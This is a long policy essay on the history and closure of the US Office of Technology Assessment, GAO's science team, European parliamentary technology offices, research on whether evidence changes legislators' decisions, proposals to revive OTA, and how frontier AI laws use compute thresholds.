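Six senators and six representatives, three from each party in each chamber, sat on OTA's Technology Assessment Board, so even a party with a large majority in both chambers had only half the votes. The board set policy and appointed the director for up to six years. The director was a nonvoting member, and the chair alternated between the chambers with each new Congress.

OTA had an advisory council made up of ten outsiders, whom the board chose, and the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO, since renamed). The council could review OTA's work only when the board asked. Daddario later testified that Congress had created the council in "a hurried effort" to provide for public input, and that its role was ill-defined.

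Only a congressional committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start an assessment. A chair could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Supporters presented the exclusion of ordinary members as a strength during the 1972 debate, and it probably was, since requests from all 535 members would have swamped a small office. But it also meant that most members never had a reason to deal with OTA.

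Executive agencies had to give OTA information when it asked. The board could also issue subpoenas but apparently never did. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, said in the Statecraft interview *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that this was because many board members also chaired standing committees and could put pressure on a reluctant agency themselves.

### From request to report

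A study usually began before anyone had formally asked for it. OTA's staff talked to committee aides about their concerns and suggested topics. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) quotes a Senate aide who said OTA was continually "lobbying" legislators to request work. Warner counts fifteen stages between these first conversations and the end of a project.

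A committee's chair and its senior minority member normally made the formal request together. Staff checked that OTA had the people and money, that it could say something useful, and that interest was "broad and bipartisan", according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Assessment Process*. The director then put a proposal to the board. Board meetings averaged less than an hour, and members usually approved proposals by acclamation because their aides had settled any disagreements beforehand.

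OTA then assigned a small team, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, and appointed an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people. For a study of drug companies' research costs, published in 1993, the panel included economists, activists, company officials, liberals and conservatives. A panel met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA did not ask panel members to agree, and it took full responsibility for what it published.

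The team reviewed existing research, held workshops, visited sites and hired contractors to analyse particular questions. Congress had originally expected contractors to do almost everything. Blair says their reports were too technical and abstract for committee staff to absorb, so OTA's own analysts took over most of the writing.

As many as 75 to 100 outsiders might review the draft. The team decided which criticisms to accept, but it had to send the director a memo listing the main ones and its responses. The board also saw the memo, and normally took about two weeks to approve the report. The committee then received the report, every member of Congress received a summary, and the public could buy a copy. OTA also wrote one-page versions, which staff called "Senator-sized summaries".

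The finished report described several policy options and their likely consequences. OTA made recommendations in its first assessment, but Blair thinks it soon realized this was a mistake. The drug study did not endorse either side of the argument over prices, but it found that NIH had no way to protect the public's investment in drugs that government scientists helped to discover.

George Brown, a California Democrat on OTA's board, was not sure that Congress needed a list of options. *Little-Known Agency Draws Worldwide Interest* (Burnham, 1984) quotes him as saying "we need clear strategic advice". But a recommendation on drug prices would have required OTA's unelected analysts to decide how much profit companies deserve.

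In a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, Richard Sclove argued that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because analysts make value judgements whenever they choose what to study and how to frame it. OTA's panels partly addressed this problem, since people who disagree about a subject will notice when a draft favours one side. Panel members would have been less likely to notice an assumption they all shared. Former staff also disagree about how well OTA heard from people who belonged to no organised group.

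An assessment typically took 18 to 24 months and cost about $500,000. Congress capped OTA's permanent staff at 143 from 1985, and temporary specialists brought the total to about 200. Its budget rose from $2 million in its first year to a peak of $21.3 million in the 1995 fiscal year, although adjusted for inflation it was largest in 1992. Estimates of how many outsiders helped each year range from 1,500 to nearly 5,000, depending on the source and whom it counted.

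### The patronage years

Daddario became the first director. The act that created OTA never defined "technology assessment," and board members treated it as an extension of their own offices, with several placing their aides on its staff. In 1976 a House commission found that OTA was falling "substantially short" of expectations, partly because of inexperience.

The row became public in May 1977, when Daddario suddenly resigned. Newspapers reported that Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, had forced him out to make room for a Kennedy aide. Marjorie Holt, a Republican, left the board, complaining that Kennedy dominated it. The columnist William Safire called OTA "the happy hunting ground for Kennedy apparatchiks". Kennedy and Daddario both denied the story. Whether or not it was true, board members' aides did work inside OTA, so outsiders had good reason to doubt its independence.

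Russell Peterson, OTA's second director, made its most important reform, though people often credit his successor, John Gibbons, with rescuing the agency. Peterson, a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware, took the job only after the heads of the national academies had warned him to insist on the power to hire and fire. When he used it, two senators on the board objected, and one threatened to halve OTA's budget. Peterson recalled telling the senator that he "would rather have half the budget and a credible organization". Peterson won, and board members lost their power to place aides on the staff.

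Peterson then lost a fight over what OTA should study. He asked more than 5,000 outsiders for ideas and drew up a list of long-term priorities, such as water supply, food and disease prevention. This was close to what Daddario had first wanted. But several committee chairs sat on the board, and they saw that every study on Peterson's list would use staff who might otherwise have worked on their requests. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, also objected to a proposed study of population growth that touched on contraception. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half in the job.

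Gibbons, a physicist, kept control of hiring but went back to answering committees' requests. He used the advisory council to help anticipate what Congress would need and worked hard to keep OTA out of party quarrels. Some scientists regretted the compromise. Frank Press, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Burnham that OTA did good work but had become too popular with Congress to look far enough ahead.

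### The paper the Pentagon wanted withdrawn

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles that critics called "Star Wars". OTA hired Ashton Carter, a physicist who much later became secretary of defense, to find out whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could provide such a shield. According to the preface to Carter's *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, OTA commissioned such background papers to keep itself up to date. Two senators on the Foreign Relations Committee, one from each party, asked for this one while Carter was still working on it.

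Background papers went through few of the usual checks. Carter had no advisory panel, and the board did not have to approve his paper. His contract cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 limit on what the director could spend on his own authority. Board members received the paper on 23 April 1984, and one of the senators released it the next day. On 25 April Gibbons read long passages from it to the committee. Carter had concluded that the shield was so unlikely to work as advertised that neither the public nor the government should count on it.

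On 4 June William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper because, according to the Pentagon, it contained numerous errors. Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms to three outsiders: a retired air force general, a former Pentagon official and Charles Townes, a physicist who had helped invent the laser. All three advised him to stand by the paper, and he did. Warner complained that none of them was sympathetic to missile defence, but he gave evidence only about Townes, who had publicly opposed Reagan's plan.

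Warner also accused OTA of publishing secrets. He said that Carter and his OTA supervisor showed a draft to an army office, which warned them that some passages were sensitive and that other offices were responsible for them, and that they then published without clearance from those offices. A Pentagon inquiry found nobody there deliberately at fault, and the FBI declined to investigate without a request from the board or one of the executive agencies involved. OTA and the Pentagon then began drafting a clearance procedure.

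Carter's conclusion has held up so far, since no country has built a shield that could stop a large nuclear attack. OTA reached similar conclusions in 1985 and 1988, after full studies with advisory panels. In the 1988 study, it found that the system would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone needed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*.

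Warner's complaints about procedure were better founded. Newspapers, a former presidential candidate and the senator who released the paper treated one contractor's opinion as OTA's own, and Gibbons had encouraged this by reading that opinion out at a hearing. Two of Warner's remedies were sensible: the board should approve everything OTA published, and any study that relied on an agency's information should include that agency's comments. He was not hostile to the office, and thought its quality controls were as careful as those of Congress's other research agencies.

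Conservatives were still divided about OTA four years later. Reppert (1988) found in *OTA Emerges as Nonpartisan Player* that OTA had largely overcome their early suspicion, but that same year Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called its work on missile defence "both pernicious and distorted".

### What the reports changed

OTA's clearest influence on a law came from a study of lie detectors. A House committee asked in 1983 how well polygraphs worked, and OTA's staff reviewed the existing research. They found that the tests detected lies better than chance in criminal investigations, but that error rates could be considerable. They found no scientific support for using the tests to screen employees. The New Atlantis traces the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 "in no small part" to these findings.

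That act stops most private companies from testing job applicants and staff, but it exempts the government. OTA's most damaging finding was about security screening, which is done mainly by the government. The polygraph is no more accurate when the government uses it, so Congress followed the science for companies but not for its own security agencies. Perhaps members thought that catching spies justified using a poor test, which was a judgment they were entitled to make.

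OTA was much less useful in the first political fight over genetics. Its *Impacts of Applied Genetics* came out five years after members had asked for it and three years after the bills on recombinant DNA had died. Members had to rely on witnesses to judge whether Senator Kennedy's proposed commission was a sensible idea, and many of those witnesses were biologists with a strong stake in the answer.

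OTA did better with the human genome. In the mid-1980s the Department of Energy proposed to map and sequence all human DNA, and many biologists feared that such a large project would take money from ordinary grants. NIH also wanted to run it. In February 1988 a National Academy of Sciences committee recommended spending $200 million a year under one lead agency. OTA's *Mapping Our Genes* followed in April and compared several arrangements, including a lead agency, a joint task force and a consortium with industry. Senators had already proposed a bill to create a consortium. That October NIH and the department agreed to coordinate their work, and Congress continued to fund both.

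Members received the report while they were still deciding and could use it to compare the Academy's plan with the alternatives. But the agencies had their own reason to make a deal, to keep Congress from imposing one, so OTA deserves only part of the credit for the result.

Blair thinks OTA was most useful when a committee could keep consulting the team after the report came out. When Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, both sides on the committees involved asked OTA's analysts how particular provisions would affect particular states. OTA had also studied whether the electricity system would break down if Congress allowed more competition. It found that a careful transition was technically possible, which helped John Dingell, the House committee chairman whom the power companies were lobbying.

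These successes were unusual. OTA's output was enormous, but its reports only occasionally had a clear effect on a decision, according to *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?*, published in The Scientist as the office closed. Bruce Bimber, a political scientist who wrote a 1996 book about OTA, thought it mostly helped committees frame issues and set an agenda, usually in obscure fields. This kind of influence is hard to see, which makes it hard to defend when someone proposes to cut the budget. One former analyst also pointed out that good advice sometimes persuades Congress to do nothing, and nobody records the bad bills that members decide not to pass.

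### The votes of 1995

Gibbons left in 1993 to become President Clinton's science adviser. Roger Herdman, a doctor who had run OTA's health division, replaced him, began cutting managers and tried to speed up the reports. A handful of conservatives tried to end OTA's funding that year and failed. Republicans then promised to cut what Congress spent on itself, and in November 1994 they won both chambers for the first time in forty years. Senate Republicans soon proposed to abolish OTA.

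Board members from both parties defended the office. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving most of its money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, which would have cut 50 of 190 jobs and reduced the cost from $22 million to $15 million. On 21 June 1995 the House appeared to reject the plan by a single vote, and Democrats protested that the chair had closed the voting while members were still trying to vote. The House voted again the next day and approved the plan by 220 to 204.

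The Senate Appropriations Committee rejected the transfer, arguing that a merger would "substantially harm" the Congressional Research Service. Ernest Hollings, a Democrat who had served on the board since 1973, then asked the full Senate to keep a smaller OTA. Senators set his amendment aside on 20 July by 54 to 45. The final law gave OTA $3.6 million to close down. "We came up a few votes short," Kennedy wrote in a letter printed in OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

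Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created OTA, so it could restart the office by funding it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) called for this in November.

### Why it lost

Saving money cannot have been the main reason. OTA cost about 1 per cent of Congress's own budget, and Houghton's plan would have cut that cost by nearly a third while keeping the work going. Abolishing a whole agency let Republicans show they were willing to make sacrifices themselves before cutting other people's programmes, and Blair thinks this symbolism mattered. The gesture did not work very well, since Bimber found that journalists mostly treated the closure either as short-sighted or as the end of a minor perk, like free ice deliveries.

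Packard told the House that OTA duplicated the work of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, a complaint a Democratic subcommittee chairman had also made in 1979. But the Senate committee that refused Houghton's plan said it did so because the purposes and methods of OTA and the research service were "quite different", which is hard to reconcile with Packard's claim. A staff member who had worked at both recalled that anything that took two weeks counted as a major project at the research service. The National Academies did produce long studies, but their committees usually had to agree on a recommendation, while OTA avoided making recommendations.

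The complaint about speed was fairer. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee in 1995, said OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm" and that its reports often arrived after Congress had decided. Julie Gorte, a former analyst, replied that OTA worked on "termites in the basement problems" rather than urgent ones. She had a point, since OTA reissued its 1975 study of oil tanker safety after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, and congressional offices hunted for its old reports on weapons of mass destruction after the anthrax letters of 2001. But a report that will still be useful in fifteen years does little for a member who needs an answer before a vote next month. OTA could also miss slower debates, as its genetics study missed the two-year debate over recombinant DNA.

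Many Republicans believed that OTA was biased, though few gave this as a reason in public. The New Atlantis reports that some still resented the missile defence studies and remembered the quarrel over Kennedy. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, called OTA a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats" and argued that members should talk to scientists directly. Blair answered that a member who does so may hear one Nobel laureate contradict another, and needs someone independent to judge between them, much as a house buyer needs an inspector.

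OTA's staff may well have leaned to the left, but Republicans who knew its work well did not act as if its reports were biased. In 1984 Hatch had asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into the missile defence paper. That same year Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican who sat on the board for nearly twenty years, had warned that Gibbons might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of OTA by taking on such partisan subjects. Yet in 1995 both men backed amendments to save it. Bimber attributes OTA's neutrality to the fact that it answered to committee chairs and board members from both parties, so it could not favour one side without making enemies who could harm it. This would also explain why the two senators trusted it and the newcomers did not, since only people who dealt with OTA could see how it behaved.

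The newcomers had a great deal of power in 1995. Blair puts most weight on turnover, saying that about a third of the members had changed and that the new ones did not know what OTA was. OTA had served committee leaders, so it had few supporters among ordinary members when those leaders changed. Only 31 members ever sat on its board. The rule that had protected OTA from too many requests had also left it without a large group of grateful users.

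Erica Goldman makes a similar argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). She borrows a theory that advice affects decisions only when it is credible (the evidence is sound), legitimate (the process is fair to all sides) and salient (the answer reaches people when they need it). In her view, OTA took most of a decade to become credible and legitimate, never became salient, and closed because too few members ever used it.

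"Never" is too strong, given the lie detector study and the work on clean air. Her theory does help explain why OTA struggled to work faster, because trying to improve one of these qualities usually weakens another. OTA's panels, outside reviewers and bipartisan approvals made members trust its reports, but they also accounted for much of the delay.

Lack of demand does not fully explain OTA's closure either. The House voted to preserve most of its work, and the Senate came within a few votes of doing the same, so many members who had never commissioned a study still wanted someone to do them. The margin was small enough that a few more satisfied users, a better reception for the missile defence papers, or an election with fewer newcomers might have saved OTA. Nobody can show that any one of these was decisive.

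Gibbons was gloomier, and said in 2005 that a revived OTA would not be safe if its studies "repeatedly prove inconvenient to vested political interests". Blair agrees with him about the present Congress, but not about 1995, when members of the two parties still wrote some bills together in committee.

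## Advice after OTA: other models, and evidence that advice changes what legislators do

GAO, Congress's audit office, now does much of the work that OTA once did. In 2024 its science team was larger than OTA's permanent staff had ever been. Five members of the House nevertheless proposed a separate office again in October 2026. Several European parliaments have kept advice offices for more than thirty years, each designed differently. Researchers have also begun to run experiments on whether evidence changes what politicians do, and so far the clearest effects are on cheap measures with few opponents.

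### The audit office's scientists

GAO took up technology assessment in 2002 and had produced 16 assessments by 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service. In January 2019 it created a separate Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 people, and planned to have 140 analysts. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had 166 staff by the end of September 2024 and aimed to have 175 a year later. The 166 staff held 42 doctorates, in fields such as microbiology and nuclear physics.

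The team published 32 full assessments, similar to OTA's, between 2019 and February 2025. By then it had also issued 53 two-page "Spotlights", which usually take three months each. It also comments on draft bills and helps committees prepare for hearings, sometimes within 24 hours. It gave more than 90 of these consultations in 2024, and over six months it repeatedly advised one committee's staff on several AI bills.

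Some of this help concerned the dispute over dangerous pathogens. In summer 2024 the team briefed a committee chair's staff before a hearing on high-risk life sciences research and drafted questions for the witnesses. That autumn congressional staff asked the team for a list of biosafety experts outside government to help them choose witnesses for another hearing. Senator Bartlett had proposed a similar aid, a register of specialists, in 1963.

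GAO is still slow when it does original work. Its review of what gain-of-function research had achieved took two years, about as long as a typical OTA study. The team's size overstates its capacity to advise, because its members also do audits. They published 67 audit reports between 2019 and early 2025, twice as many as their technology assessments, and helped other GAO teams with 212 reports in 2024.

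GAO has tried harder than OTA did to win over ordinary members. It often starts assessments on its own initiative so that it can serve several committees at once, and it addressed a 2021 study of quantum computing to four committees and four individual members. In 2024 its senior officials began acting as "ambassadors" to members without committee leadership posts, and contacted more than 150 of them. By early 2025, staff from 50 members' offices, fewer than one in ten, had attended its science talks.

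The weakest part of GAO's science advice is probably early warning. In 2019 a review that Congress had requested from the National Academy of Public Administration found gaps in four kinds of scientific support. The largest was in "horizon scanning", or spotting important technologies before legislators ask about them. GAO now says it has substantially closed all four gaps. It published its first paper on future trends in November 2024, covering gene editing, semiconductor crystals made in space and biodegradable plastics. A second, on brain implants, general-purpose robots and space debris, followed in April 2026. Two papers in seven years is a modest output. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that requests and legal mandates from Congress take up at least 95 per cent of GAO's resources.

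The team also depends on the budget of GAO, whose main job is to look for problems in the executive branch. In June 2025, while the Trump administration was in conflict with GAO, House Republicans proposed cutting its funding from about $812 million to $415 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that the cut would eliminate at least 2,200 jobs and reverse the growth of the agency's scientific expertise, MeriTalk reports.

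Congress left the budget flat instead. Costs kept rising, so even the larger budget GAO requested for 2027 would pay for a tenth fewer staff than the agency had in September 2024. House Republicans proposed another cut in 2026. POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, asked both chambers to reject it in a letter titled *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026). The science team is unlikely to keep growing while the rest of the agency shrinks.

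### What the other advisers add

The Congressional Research Service works for every member of Congress, and its main strength is speed. Its analysts summarise existing research on whatever subject members are considering. They rarely gather new evidence, so their help is limited when a field is too new to have much research.

The National Academies are non-profit bodies outside the government, although Congress chartered the first in 1863. Congress can order and pay for a study, and the Academies appoint a committee of leading experts, who mostly work unpaid. The committees normally look for a consensus (Graves and Schuman 2020, *Science, Technology, and Democracy*). This helps legislators who want to know what most specialists agree on. It is less useful when specialists disagree, or when the choice depends on how much risk the public should accept, because a committee seeking agreement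 may leave out the arguments legislators most need to hear.

Members can also get expert help through fellowship programmes such as TechCongress, which place technologists in congressional offices, as the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) describes. Fellows cost Congress little and are available every day, but each works for one office, and most move on after about a year. Lobbyists also supply advice and draft bills, and they stay much longer.

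### Four European offices

European parliaments set up their offices while OTA was still open, and borrowed its idea without copying its design.

| Office | Who chooses the questions | Who does the work | How long an answer takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (Britain, 1989) | A board made up mainly of MPs and peers | Staff advisers and doctoral students on placements | A few months for a note of about four pages |
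| Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (Germany, 1990) | The research committee, from proposals by other committees and party groups | A research institute in Karlsruhe, with outside contractors | Often a year or two |
| Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (France, 1983) | The leaders of either chamber, committees, or large enough groups of members | Members of parliament, with help from staff and a scientific council | Often a year or more, less for short notes |
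| Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (European Parliament, 1987) | A panel of members, from proposals by any member or committee | Mostly outside contractors, whom parliamentary staff supervise | Several months to more than a year |

The British office's four-page briefings come closest to what a busy legislator would read. Its advisers interview people from universities, companies, government and campaign groups, ask outsiders to check the draft, and make no recommendations. An MP can learn from a briefing what a dispute is about and who is on each side, though four pages are too few to settle a hard one.

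The German parliament hires its experts through a contract with a university institute, which it puts out to bid again every few years. The staff therefore work for an academic employer, and their careers don't depend on any politician. The party groups usually agree on the topics before work starts, which protects the reports from charges of bias but excludes questions that one party would rather not ask. A report that takes two years fits the legislative timetable as poorly as OTA's reports did.

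France's parliamentary office is the most unusual, because its 18 deputies and 18 senators do the investigating themselves. One or two of them take on a subject, hold hearings, visit laboratories, and sign a report with recommendations. In 1990 the deputy Christian Bataille wrote the office's report on radioactive waste, after local protests had stopped the search for a burial site. He then steered the resulting law through the National Assembly in 1991. It ordered fifteen years of research on three ways of dealing with the waste, and Parliament returned to the question on schedule in 2006. This was a better use of a pause than either American suspension of gain-of-function research, because legislators had said what they wanted to find out and when they would decide.

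Bataille could do this because he was both the adviser and a voting member of the chamber. The risk is that a politician who investigates a subject will find what his party hopes to find. The French office reduces this risk by publishing hearings and consulting its scientific council, but its reports are political in a way that OTA tried to avoid.

The European Parliament relies on contractors, as Congress originally expected OTA to do. Parliamentary staff write short briefings to make the long studies easier to absorb. Any member can propose a topic to the Parliament's panel, so more people have access to it than had access to OTA.

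Denmark tried a fifth design. The Danish Board of Technology, founded in the 1980s, brought together panels of about fifteen lay people, who questioned experts for several days and wrote their own report. Graves and Schuman may have had this design in mind when they urged Congress to borrow participatory methods from abroad. The board's 1987 panel on gene technology played a similar role nationally to that of the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After that panel, the Danish parliament kept genetically modified animals out of its first biotechnology research programme.

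All four offices in the table are far smaller than OTA was, so closing them would save little money, but that does not guarantee their survival. Denmark's board was also small, and in 2011 the government decided to end its public funding, leaving it to continue as a private foundation. Parliamentary systems may matter more. In Britain, Germany and France, the government normally has a majority in the main chamber, and a small advice office does little to threaten it.

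### Whether evidence changes decisions

OTA's supporters could name laws that its reports seemed to have influenced, but they couldn't show what Congress would have done without the reports. Researchers can test the effect of evidence by giving it to randomly chosen legislators and comparing them with the rest.

Max Crowley and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment, in the US Congress, and described it in *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021). They recruited 96 congressional offices and more than 200 researchers who worked on child and family policy, and picked at random which would take part. They asked the chosen offices what they needed to know, trained the chosen researchers to work with legislators, and introduced the two groups to each other.

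Staff in participating offices later rated research as more valuable for understanding an issue than staff in other offices did. Members from the participating offices also introduced more bills that drew on research evidence. The second result is more convincing because bills are public documents, while staff who enjoyed the programme may give generous survey answers.

Most bills never become law, however, and a member can add research to a bill after deciding what it should say. Some of the investigators ran the programme they were testing. Child welfare is probably also an easy subject, since members of both parties want children to be safe and no industry stands to lose much money.

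*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, describes a larger experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities that measured whether a policy changed. The researchers first tested whether local officials wanted evidence, and found that mayors and other officials would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations. The officials changed their beliefs when they saw the findings, and they valued studies with larger samples more. This is encouraging because it suggests that when politicians ignore research, the reason isn't always that they don't care about it.

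The team then told a random selection of mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters, a large effect for a short briefing. But a mayor can order letters without winning a vote, and the letters cost very little and bring in money. The mayors therefore faced almost none of the obstacles that bills on recombinant DNA or dangerous viruses did.

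Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 30 American cities that had run 73 trials of small changes to their communications, such as rewording a letter. The cities adopted the change in only 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. They were much more likely to adopt a change to something they were already sending out than to start sending something new. Advice for legislators may work the same way. If so, GAO's comments on a bill that a committee is already writing are more likely to be used than a long report on a subject that nobody has scheduled.

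Politicians' existing beliefs also affect how they read evidence. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) gave 954 Danish politicians simple figures on how well two service providers were performing and asked which was better. When the researchers labelled one provider as public and the other as private, politicians tended to misread the numbers in favour of the kind they preferred. More evidence made this bias stronger, although the researchers had expected it to correct the mistake. The result suggests that adding more studies is a poor way to persuade a member who has taken a side. But this was a brief survey, so it doesn't show that long reports are useless to a committee with months to debate them.

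Legislators also respond quickly to information about what their constituents think. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled voters across New Mexico about a state spending plan and gave the results to a random half of the lower house's 70 members. Members who received their own constituents' results were much more likely to vote in line with them. An adviser who can report only what the science shows is therefore competing with sources of information that helps members keep their seats.

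Interviews and surveys help explain these results. *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament* (2017), a study by the British parliamentary office and University College London, found that people at Westminster used the word "research" for almost anything from official statistics to a charity's report. They judged research largely by whether they trusted its source, and used it both to question ministers and to support arguments they had already chosen to make.

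Carol Weiss, who interviewed congressional committee staff in the 1980s, likewise found that they used analysis most often to back up an existing position. She thought this was still useful, because good evidence helps a side hold its supporters together and win over waverers. The campaigners for British embryo research used evidence this way between 1985 and 1990.

None of these experiments tested a permanent advice office or involved a choice to restrict research. They support a narrower hope, that trusted people who arrive at the right moment can change a bill's contents and the views of undecided members.

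### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, H.R. 10946. Its other sponsors are Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and physicist Bill Foster, and California Republican Jay Obernolte. Even technically trained members are lay people on most subjects. In the sponsors' announcement, Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Casten says he can judge energy technologies for himself but not cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

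CSRL (2026), a research group that Ralph Nader founded, reports that Takano's earlier bill, in the 2019–20 Congress, had 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican. The next version had 31 and the one after that 11, all Democrats. The support of Obernolte, a Republican, matters because a new Republican majority that did not trust OTA closed it.

The bill would bring OTA back as the Congressional Office of Technology. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could serve on its staff for up to one year. It would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating work. It would also still produce longer assessments, according to the Federation of American Scientists'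 *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

The two-week rule is a direct response to the complaint that OTA's reports arrived after the vote. But two weeks is too short to assemble a balanced panel and send a draft to dozens of reviewers, so the rule removes most of what made those reports trustworthy. Erica Goldman, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' account of why OTA failed, expects members to bring their questions early if the office does its job well, which would give it time to do some of the work before the two weeks begin.

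The visiting experts would bring current knowledge, which permanent staff lose in a fast-moving field. They might be returning to companies with an interest in the answer, so the office would need strict rules about which subjects they could work on. The one-year limit is a more basic problem, because OTA's assessments usually took longer than that and visitors would leave before finishing them. Visitors would be better suited to quick answers, with permanent staff in charge of the long studies.

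The bill does not say how much money the office would get. Will reports that the last request was for $6 million. At GAO's average cost per employee this year, that would pay for about 27 people, roughly a fifth of OTA's permanent staff, before rent or computers. An office that small could not both meet a two-week deadline for 541 members and write deep assessments.

#### Reviving the old law

Congress may not need the bill to reopen OTA, because the 1972 act is still in force. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress could reopen the office by funding it and re-establishing its board and advisory council. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. Kinzler (2026) argues in *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment* that the Democrats can easily revive OTA without legislation when they take control of Congress in January 2027. The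 money would still have to come through a spending law that the president signs, but a line in a spending bill is much easier to pass than a new act.

The drawback is that Congress would get the 1972 design back, including the limit on who can start a study, which weakened OTA's support among ordinary members. The director may start studies after consulting the board, so the board could soften this limit without a new law by telling the director to take up good suggestions from any member.

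#### The case against a new office

Opponents of OTA said in 1995 that it duplicated the work of other agencies. That argument is stronger now because GAO, which had no technology assessment team then, has one with more than 160 people, years of practice and a good reputation with both parties. Tim Persons, who led the team in its early years, answered criticism of Congress's expertise by pointing to the technical advice, prototypes and training the team already provided. He was defending his own agency, but the team's work since then supports his claim. A new office would need years to earn the same trust, and would probably recruit some of the same scientists.

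Congress could instead strengthen the sources of advice it already has. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, offered members two draft bills. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would write GAO's team into law for ten years, at $13.4 million a year, and require it to scan for new technologies. At GAO's average costs, that would pay for about 60 people, little more than a third of the present team, so it only makes sense as an addition to GAO's ordinary budget. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science adviser to send each question to the right expert. The Academy of Public Administration recommended a similar adviser in 2019. The Academy did not evaluate bringing back OTA, because Congress had already chosen to build up GAO.

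Supporters of a separate office answer that GAO thinks like an auditor. Its staff are used to checking whether federal programmes follow the rules, but most of the research that worries legislators is not a federal programme. Graves and Schuman proposed a compromise in which GAO would keep most of OTA's old work, especially on federal spending, while a small new office would look further ahead and answer faster.

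This division seems best because GAO has had the least time for looking ahead. It would work only if the new office could refuse some requests. Russell Peterson failed to get that power when he ran OTA, and a promise to answer every question within two weeks would make it harder to get.

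## How laws on frontier AI use the same instruments

No law in force in the European Union or the United States limits how capable an AI model may be, or requires a company to get a licence before training one. Existing laws mostly require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further and lets officials fine a developer or make it withdraw a model. Members of Congress have proposed emergency orders and an outright ban, but Congress has passed neither. NIH could impose rules on biologists because it funded their research, but none of these measures relies on public money, because companies pay for frontier AI themselves.

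| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who can stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with power to fine model developers since August 2026 | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Nobody, under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Nobody, under this law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Nobody, under this law |
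| FRONTIER Act | Bill in a House committee | The secretary of commerce, with court review afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in Congress | A new federal department |

### Counting computation

The models behind chatbots consist of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In training, computers make the model predict the next fragment of a text, measure its error and adjust the parameters slightly, trillions of times. Each addition or multiplication of numbers with decimals in this process is a floating-point operation. A compute threshold is the total number of these operations above which a law's duties apply.

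*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and also counts operations on whole numbers.

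Training a standard model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or text fragment, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the European threshold and well under the Californian one.

Computation is a convenient measure because developers have to plan and pay for it in advance. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that the AI Act's preamble expects companies to know before a model is finished that it will cross the compute threshold. The 14-day rule is similarly easy to check, since anyone can count days. But a British scientist who keeps an embryo past day 14 commits a crime, while a company that crosses the compute threshold only takes on extra duties. Days also track an embryo's development much more closely than computation tracks what a model can do.

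Most American measures add a financial threshold to spare universities and small firms. In California, the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The bill originally set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to answer opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. A company with wealthy investors and no revenue could train a very powerful model and stay below either threshold.

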